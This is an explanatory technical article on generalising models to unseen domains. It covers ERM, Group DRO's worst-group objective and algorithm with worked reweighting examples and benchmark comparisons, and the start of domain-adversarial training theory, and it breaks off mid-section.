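# Group DRO and domain-adversarial training for generalisation to unseen domains: how they work and how they compare with ordinary training

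## What is generalisation to unseen domains, and why is ordinary training the baseline?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on labelled data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. The problem arises whenever a model is used somewhere new, such as at another hospital or with another camera. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) and domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are two well-known methods that researchers apply to this problem. Both change the training process by using a record of which source each example came from. They are worth using only if they improve on ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which doesn't use that record.

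### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast-cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included it in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic changes of data. They cut the slides into small square patches and trained a network on 302,436 patches from three hospitals to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. They used data from a fourth hospital to choose settings and tested the network on the fifth, which they picked because its patches looked most unlike the rest.

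The network correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the three training hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The 93.2% is probably slightly inflated, because those held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches. Harder slides at the fifth hospital don't fully explain the drop. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Earlier work on similar slides had traced most of the variation between hospitals to staining, the dyeing that makes tissue visible under a microscope.

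Each hospital here is a *domain*, a source of data with its own probability distribution $P_d$ over pairs of an input $x$ (the patch) and a label $y$ (tumour or no tumour). Data from any distribution other than the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*. A *group* is a labelled subset of the training data on which we want to protect the model's accuracy. It can be a whole domain or a combination of a label and another attribute, such as "waterbirds on a land background".

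That combination comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds to study *spurious correlations*, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not everywhere. They placed most waterbirds on water backgrounds and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by using the background and ignoring the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8% on the training set.

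The tumour detector fails differently. A new stain can cause errors because it produces images unlike any in training, even though the hospital alone gives no clue to the label. Koh and colleagues balanced Camelyon17 so that every hospital contributes as many normal patches as tumour patches.

### Average loss and ERM

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. That number is the *loss*, $\ell(f(x), y)$, where $f$ is the model. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A tumour patch that the model rates 90% likely to be tumour then costs 0.11, and one that it rates 10% likely costs 2.30. The quantity an engineer would like to make small is the *risk*, the expected loss over the whole distribution $P$:

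$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has $P$, only a finite sample from it. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described the standard way round the difficulty, which is to put the average loss over the $n$ training examples in place of the risk and choose the model that makes the average smallest:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

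This is ERM, which includes least squares, maximum likelihood and the usual way of training a neural network. When the data come from several domains, the simplest approach is to pool them. Zhu, Deng and colleagues call this pooling-ERM in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025). They write it as an average within each domain and then across domains, so a small hospital counts as much as a large one. Averaging over all examples, as in the formula above, gives the large hospital more weight. In both versions, the model's only input is the patch.

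In Vapnik's theory, ERM is sound when the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the class of candidate models is not too rich for the amount of data. The average training loss is then close to the true risk for every model in the class at once, so the model with the smallest training loss has nearly the smallest risk. This guarantee covers only risk on that same distribution, so it does not extend to patches from the fifth hospital, which come from a different one.

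### Featuriser and classifier

A network divides into two parts, and some methods for new domains act mainly on one of them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the model as $f = w \circ \phi$. The *featuriser* $\phi$ turns the input into a list of numbers called features, usually the activations of the network's last hidden layer. The *classifier* $w$, often a single linear layer, turns the features into a label. ERM trains the two together with a loss that depends only on the output of $w$, so nothing in the loss discourages $\phi$ from recording the hospital along with the tissue.

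Real featurisers do record the medical centre. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) examined ten publicly available pathology foundation models, which are large networks meant to supply features for many tasks on tissue slides. The features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When a classifier built on those features mistook one cancer for another, the error could be traced to images of the wrong class from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues later tested twenty such models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), none was fully robust, and accuracy still dropped between centres after both the stain and the features were corrected.

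### Three settings that are easy to confuse

In *domain generalisation*, the learner has labelled examples from several domains and nothing from the test domain. For the detector, that means training on slides from three hospitals and testing on slides from the fifth, without having seen any from there before. Zhu and colleagues credit the first formulation to Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, who had in mind the medical task of sorting cells in flow cytometry data. Their version let the predictor use the overall distribution of the test inputs when making predictions. Most later work doesn't allow this and looks for a model that predicts a label from a single input.

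In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the learner also gets unlabelled examples from the test domain. The detector's designers would have slides from the fifth hospital that no pathologist had marked. This is easier than generalising to an unseen domain, because training can take account of how the new stain looks. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) designed DANN for this setting in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, using labelled examples from one source domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain.

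Under *subpopulation shift*, the test domains all appear in training, but their proportions change. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is its share of the training data. In domain generalisation, every test domain has a training share of zero. Subpopulation shift is generally scored by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, while domain generalisation is usually scored by average accuracy on the new domain. Sagawa and colleagues developed their version of Group DRO for subpopulation shift. They assumed that every training example has a group label and that the test distribution is some mixture of the training groups.

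| Setting | What the learner has in training | What the test data are | Method designed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from several domains | A new domain | Neither DANN nor Group DRO |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled examples from one or more domains, plus unlabelled examples from the test domain | That test domain | DANN |
| Subpopulation shift | Labelled examples from every group, with the group recorded | The same groups in other proportions | Group DRO |

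Researchers now test both methods on domain generalisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include them among their domain-generalisation algorithms, and Koh and colleagues ran Group DRO on new domains "for completeness", while noting that its developers had made it for subpopulation shift. In this setting, DANN has no unlabelled data from the test domain, so it can only compare the training domains with one another. Group DRO's premise that the test data are a mixture of its training groups no longer holds, since the fifth hospital is not a mixture of the first three.

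Some real tasks combine these settings. In one WILDS dataset of satellite images, the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions of the world.

### The assumption that training data cannot check

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. We would expect it to work just as well on a photograph where that pixel is yellow. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) point out that two rules fit the training photographs equally well: "cat or dog", and "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if the pixel is yellow". A network could represent the second almost as easily as the first. The rules disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel in that corner, and more red-pixel photographs would not help to distinguish them. Aaronson and colleagues trace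 the puzzle to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1946 defined "grue" as, roughly, green until some future date and blue afterwards, so that every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence for green and for grue.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, turn the puzzle into a bound. Take two processes that could have generated the data. On the training inputs their outputs differ by a root-mean-square amount of at most $\varepsilon$, and the observations carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any procedure that looks at $n$ training examples and names the true process will, for at least one of the two processes, be right with probability no greater than

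$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the processes agree exactly on the training inputs, the ceiling is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, a coin toss. If they differ by a thousandth of the noise and there are 10,000 examples, it is 52%. Cross-validation is such a procedure, and so is comparing losses on held-out data from the training distribution. Outside the training inputs the two processes can differ by any amount.

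Training on several domains helps expose rules that work at one training hospital and fail at another. Aguilar and colleagues, whose result concerns a single body of training data, acknowledge that multiple environments can supply some of the missing structure. But a rule that holds at all three training hospitals and fails at the next one still goes undetected. An engineer can leave out each hospital in turn and test on it, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this check assumes training and test domains are drawn from a common population of domains. Three hospitals are a very small sample of such a population, and Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because it was unusual.

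This ambiguity shows up in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields of models that score equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues trained the same network ten times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. Some models did well at both the old hospitals and the new one, but there was no reliable way to identify them from the training or validation data. Across eight of the ten WILDS datasets, however, repeated runs varied about as much on familiar data (2.0 points on average) as on shifted data (2.6).

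Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can do without this assumption, even in the easier setting where the learner has unlabelled test inputs. They considered two conditions, that the inputs in the two domains are similarly distributed and that some single classifier has low error in both. If either condition fails, success is no longer guaranteed, even if each input has the same correct label in both domains. The result also applies to domain generalisation, because the learner there has even less information. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a newer framework, where a guarantee still requires structural assumptions that connect the observed region to the test region, even when some error is allowed.

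The assumption can be modest. Aaronson and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a learned rule that depends on only a few features will carry over to a new distribution if the training and test data are alike on the features that the learned rule and the true rule use. The two distributions can differ greatly on everything else. The cat-and-dog classifier will therefore carry over under this condition if it has learned the simple rule. But the condition depends partly on the test distribution, which is by definition unavailable during training.

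### ERM as a bet, and two others

ERM assumes that the classifier that best fits the pooled training domains will also fit a new domain well. Zhu and colleagues describe when this is reasonable. In most image benchmarks, a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, so a single classifier can be the best one in every domain, and pooling does no harm in principle. In other tasks, the right label for the same input depends on the domain, as when two sets of readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. No classifier that ignores the domain can then be best in all of them. This limit applies equally to DANN and Group DRO in their usual form, because their trained models do not receive the domain as input either.

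ERM is the baseline because most practitioners would use it by default. It also needs no domain labels, so any improvement another method makes over it shows the benefit of collecting those labels and using a more complex method. ERM has also been hard to beat, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats the strength of well-tuned ERM as the starting point for any new comparison.

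Group DRO assumes that a model that performs well on its worst training group will also perform well on a domain it has not trained on. Domain-adversarial training relies on a different assumption, that features from which the domain cannot be predicted will still predict the label in a new domain.

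## How does Group DRO train a model for its worst group?

ERM can reach a low average loss by doing well on common groups and badly on rare ones. Group DRO prevents this by giving the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. It uses the same network, data and loss function as ERM.

### The objective

Suppose the training data fall into $m$ groups. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of group $g$, and let $R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on that group. ERM in effect minimises an average of these losses, weighted by each group's share of the training data. Those shares can depend on how people happened to collect the data. In a medical example from *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), a group consists of patients who had the same combination of tests. Its size depends on how often doctors ordered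 that combination, which may change as clinical practice changes.

Sagawa and colleagues prepare for every possible set of shares. They assume that the test distribution is some mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where the weights $q_g$ are unknown but are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weights is the probability simplex, $\Delta_m$. For three groups it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one group. The goal is the model whose loss is smallest under the worst mixture:

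$$\min_f\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(f)$$

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many mixtures, but it has a simple answer. For a fixed model the losses $R_g(f)$ are fixed numbers, and a weighted average of numbers can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(f)\ \le\ \Big(\sum_g q_g\Big)\max_g R_g(f)\ =\ \max_g R_g(f)$$

Putting all the weight on the worst group reaches this limit. In geometric terms, the sum is a linear function of $q$, and a linear function on a simplex peaks at a vertex. The objective is therefore the same as

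$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R_g(f)$$

In training, the average loss over each group's examples stands in for $R_g$.

Suppose there are three training hospitals of equal size. One tumour detector has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 at the three, and another has a loss of 0.7 at each. The first is better under ERM, because its average loss is 0.6 rather than 0.7, while the second is better under Group DRO, because its worst loss is 0.7 rather than 1.1. The second is also the safer choice when the future mix of slides from these three hospitals is unknown.

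### Why the user has to supply the groups

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means minimising the worst-case loss over a set of distributions, and it is older than Group DRO. In many earlier versions, a hypothetical adversary shifted weight between individual training examples rather than groups, up to some limit, to make the loss as high as possible.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that this achieves little in classification. If we measure a classifier by its error rate, the adversary does best by putting more weight on the misclassified examples, whatever they look like. The resulting error rate depends only on how common those examples were originally. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate, unless the adversary can push every classifier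 to 100%. For the smooth losses used in training, they showed that the robust problem amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

Their remedy was to let the adversary change the proportions of user-defined groups but not the relative weights of examples within a group. Under one common limit on the adversary, the worst-case loss then equals the ordinary loss plus a constant times the standard deviation of the loss across groups, so a model can reduce its worst-case loss by making its loss more even across groups. With linear models on the standard Adult dataset, grouped by class label, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% under ERM to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Group DRO in the form described above removes the limit and allows any mixture of the groups.

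*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. The researchers then sorted the sentences into topics automatically and trained for the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how much any topic's share could grow. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

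They also found a weakness in the worst-group objective. Some text is hard for any model to predict, and training on the raw loss put almost all the emphasis on difficult topics such as long news stories, even where the model had little left to gain. So they subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the best loss achievable on it, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. Sagawa and colleagues' objective has no such correction. A hospital with many wrongly labelled slides would have a high loss under any detector, and Group DRO could concentrate training on that hospital. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, proposed another partial remedy, minimising the average of the $k$ highest group losses instead of the single highest.

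### The algorithm, and one update by hand

The obvious procedure would be to find the worst group, take a training step on it and repeat. But measuring every group's loss exactly takes a pass over the whole training set, and after one step a different group may be the worst. Oren and colleagues kept running averages of the topic losses and moved as much weight as they could to the topics with the highest averages. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, and their own algorithm changes the weights gradually. It repeats four steps:

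1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model's parameters $\theta$ by gradient descent, with the step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

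Steps 2 and 3 are known as exponentiated gradient ascent. The slope of the objective with respect to $q_g$ is the loss of group $g$, so a group with a higher loss gains more weight. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every weight positive.

The update is easier to follow when it covers all groups at once, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) write it in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*:

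$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\exp(\eta_q L_{g'})}$$

Here $L_g$ is the current average loss on group $g$. Start with equal weights for the three hospitals, losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, and a step size of 1:

| Hospital | Old weight | Loss | exp(loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.550 | 0.28 |
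| C | 0.333 | 1.1 | 3.004 | 1.001 | 0.51 |

The products sum to 1.958, and dividing each by that sum gives the new weights. Hospital C has about half the influence on the next training step, up from a third, and the weighted loss rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

If the losses stayed the same, ten such updates would give hospital C 99.7% of the weight, close to the vertex from the derivation. Normally, though, the model improves on hospital C, and once its loss there falls below its loss at hospital B, weight starts to move to B. A smaller step size makes the weights change more slowly. With $\eta_q = 0.01$, the first update would only give weights of 0.332, 0.333 and 0.335.

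The published algorithm is noisier because it updates one group at a time. With a step size of 1, drawing an example with loss 1.1 from hospital C would give weights of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Drawing one with loss 0.2 from hospital A would give 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, so a single draw can raise the weight of the easiest group. Over many draws, the hardest group gains the most weight because every group is equally likely to be selected.

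Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the parameter updates. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Some later users delay the reweighting. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) holds the group weights equal for the first few passes over the data, on the grounds that early in training Group DRO is very sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy examples in small groups.

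### What theory guarantees

The algorithm can be understood as a game between two players, one choosing parameters to lower the weighted loss and the other choosing weights to raise it. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all the rounds than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* that, if the losses are convex, the two players' regrets per round together limit how far the parameters, averaged over the rounds, can be from the best solution. Good methods for each player have a total regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so the regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

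Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed parameters could reach. Then

$$\text{expected } \varepsilon_T\ \le\ \frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(D^2 S^2 + H^2\log m)}$$

where $D$ limits the size of the parameter vector, $S$ the steepness of the loss and $H$ the loss itself. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

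The bound requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Logistic regression meets this condition, but deep networks don't. Convexity rules out local minima that are worse than the global one. It also ensures that the loss at the average of many parameter vectors is no higher than the average of their losses.

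Later work has done more to tighten the convex theory than to extend it to deep networks. Because of the factor $m$ in front of its bound, the 2019 analysis needs on the order of $m^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues gave a method that needs $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$, which is a small saving with four groups but a large one with hundreds. No method can do better than about $m/\varepsilon^2$ in general, but *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gets below this limit when only a few groups have a high loss at any one time. Bai and colleagues match the $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$ rate with any fixed number of examples per round from one to $m$, and their algorithm also works when the number varies, though they still assume convex losses.

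The available results for non-convex models are weaker. In *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, Khan and Xu (2026) give an algorithm that provably approaches a stationary point, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change. A stationary point can still be a poor model, and Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that stationarity doesn't guarantee learning even for a single neuron without groups. They give the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee on the loss of a single neuron trained with Group DRO. The guarantee makes assumptions about the inputs and applies to the mixture of groups on which the best neuron does worst. On that mixture, the learned neuron's loss is at most a constant multiple of the best neuron's worst-group loss, plus a small error. They also tried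 their weight update in further pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a test they call preliminary.

There is therefore no proof that Group DRO finds the lowest worst-group loss for a full-size network. In the 2019 experiments, though, the networks easily reached a low training loss on every group.

### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to improve

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets, each with a known spurious correlation. They formed one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute.

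- Waterbirds has four groups, and the smallest is the 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond hair is rare among the men. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are more common in contradictions. The smallest of the six groups, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, has such a word in a sentence that does follow.

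They fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for the images and BERT for the text, with ERM or Group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, under three training regimes.

| Dataset | Standard training: ERM | Standard training: Group DRO | Strong L2 penalty: ERM | Strong L2 penalty: Group DRO | Early stopping: ERM | Early stopping: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
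| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | – | – | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, because ERM already fitted even the worst group in the training set. ERM's accuracy on that group was at least 99.9% on all three datasets, with a loss close to zero. Since losses can't be negative, the average loss over a group of $n_g$ examples is at most $n/n_g$ times the average over all $n$ examples. For blond men in CelebA that factor is about 117, so an average training loss of 0.0001 would mean a loss of at most 0.012 on blond men. Giving a group more weight then has little effect, because the gradients being scaled up are close to zero. The 41.1% test accuracy is a failure to generalise: the network fits the blond men in the training set without learning what would identify others.

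Waterbirds is a partial exception. The ERM and Group DRO models both classified every training image correctly, yet Group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group, against 60.0% for ERM. Many networks fit the same training set perfectly, and the group weights can influence which one training produces. Sagawa and colleagues don't explain why this helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

In theory, the weights should have less influence as training continues. Zhai and colleagues studied all methods that train on a weighted average of the example losses, whether the weights are fixed or change during training, as in Group DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained with squared loss, every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, so training can only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly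 independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the labels. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at that point, which is also where ERM ends. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this by training a linear model on six images of handwritten digits with ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO. All three methods arrived at the same parameters.

The proof also extends to very wide neural networks, provided that the weights settle at positive values and training continues for long enough. Ordinary networks are narrower and are trained for a limited time, which may explain the Waterbirds gap.

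### Strong penalties and early stopping

Group DRO makes a difference only if the model can't fit every training example. Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit in two ways. The first was an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual ResNet-50 setting of 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. The second was early stopping, where they trained the image networks for a single pass over the data instead of the standard runs' 50 passes on CelebA and 300 on Waterbirds.

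When a strong penalty or early stopping keeps the model from fitting every group fully, the training objective determines which groups it fits worse. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7% under ERM but stayed at 97.5% under Group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of this advantage carried over to the test set. On CelebA with early stopping, worst-group test accuracy was 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for Group DRO. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than ERM's. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help BERT, but early stopping did.

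Zhai and colleagues' theory also implies that the penalty has to be strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse. If a penalised model can still bring its training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This result again assumes very wide networks and squared loss.

The gap between 25.0% and 88.3% overstates what Group DRO adds, since ERM reached 41.1% on CelebA with standard training. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing the best penalty and stopping point for each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still much higher than ERM's: 91.4% against 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% against 47.8% on CelebA, and 77.7% against 66.4% on MultiNLI.

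Group DRO's results depend on good validation data. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues built a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. The method also needs a group label for every training and validation example, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes as a drawback.

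Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In a test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

### An allowance for small groups

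Even with a strong penalty, a model generalises worse on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained with Group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. So even if both groups had the same training loss, the model would still do worse on the smallest group in testing.

Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance to each group's loss, which is larger for smaller groups:

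$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss on group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in it and $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. With $C = 2$, the allowance is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The small group then counts as the worst until its training loss is about 0.23 below that of the large one. The allowance would have no effect in ERM, because adding constants to an average doesn't change which model minimises it.

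The allowance raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalised, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a constant does harm. At $C = 4$, the small groups on Waterbirds improved but the large ones got worse.

The $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ form is a heuristic borrowed from general bounds on how far test loss can exceed training loss. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on the worst-group test loss of a Group DRO model and finds that the size of the smallest group is the bottleneck, so more data from the large groups can't make up for having only 56 waterbirds on land.

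### Would fixed weights do as well?

A simpler way to protect small groups is to give every group the same total weight throughout training. This is a form of importance weighting, usually called upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by drawing training examples from each group equally often, which minimises the plain average of the group losses. Worst-group test accuracy in the tuned comparison was as follows, with the standard deviation due to the finite test set in brackets.

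| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting accounts for more than 85% of Group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO leads upweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, and each lead is at most about two standard deviations of the difference. Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune on these datasets, the constant $C$. These two results are therefore weak evidence that adapting the weights during training is worth the effort. Later studies have compared Group DRO with other simple ways of balancing groups and with retraining only a network's last layer.

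On MultiNLI, however, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, and Group DRO beat upweighting by 12.9 points. Upweighting gives all groups equal weight, which suits groups that are about equally hard to fit. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that on MultiNLI this gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss is low.

If the loss is convex and mild technical conditions hold, the two-player game has an equilibrium, and the Group DRO solution also minimises the loss under the fixed weights at that equilibrium. But nobody knows those weights beforehand, and finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem.

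When the loss isn't convex, there may be no fixed weights for which the group DRO model minimises the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a one-parameter model. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but any fixed weights lead to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. To see how this can happen, suppose one setting of the parameter gives losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, a second gives 1 and 0, and a third gives 0.6 on both. Group DRO chooses the third. Under fixed weights $w$ and $1-w$, the weighted loss is 0.6 for the third setting and the smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ for the better of the other two. The smaller weight is at most 0.5, so no fixed weights make the third setting the minimum. It can still be a stationary point of a weighted loss, so gradient descent may settle there if it starts nearby.

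## How does domain-adversarial training remove domain information?

Group DRO changes how much each domain counts in the loss, but the network's features can still encode the domain. Domain-adversarial training changes the features themselves. It trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features and, at the same time, adjusts the features so that this classifier fails. The idea comes from a theorem that bounds how much a classifier's error can rise from one domain to another.

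### A bound on the error in another domain

Take a source domain $S$ with labels and a target domain $T$ without them. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a first version of the bound in 2006. Most later work uses the version from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers tasks with two labels and holds for every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers:

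$$R_T(h)\ \le\ R_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S, P_T) + \beta$$

Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates in the source and target domains. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how differently the two domains' inputs are distributed. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between the pair's disagreement rates on source and target inputs. The last term, $\beta$, is the error of the best joint classifier $h^*$, the member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest sum of source and target error.

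The proof takes three steps:

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on a target input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
3. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$.

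Adding these up gives the bound, since $R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*) = \beta$. For a tumour detector with a source error of 7%, a divergence of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 3%, the target error is at most 7 + 10 + 3 = 20%.

An engineer can measure the source error, and can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs. Measuring $\beta$ requires target labels, so Ben-David and colleagues have to assume that it is small. If no single classifier works well in both domains, $\beta$ is large and the bound does not guarantee a low target error.

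### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

A simpler relative of this divergence, the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, uses single classifiers instead of pairs:

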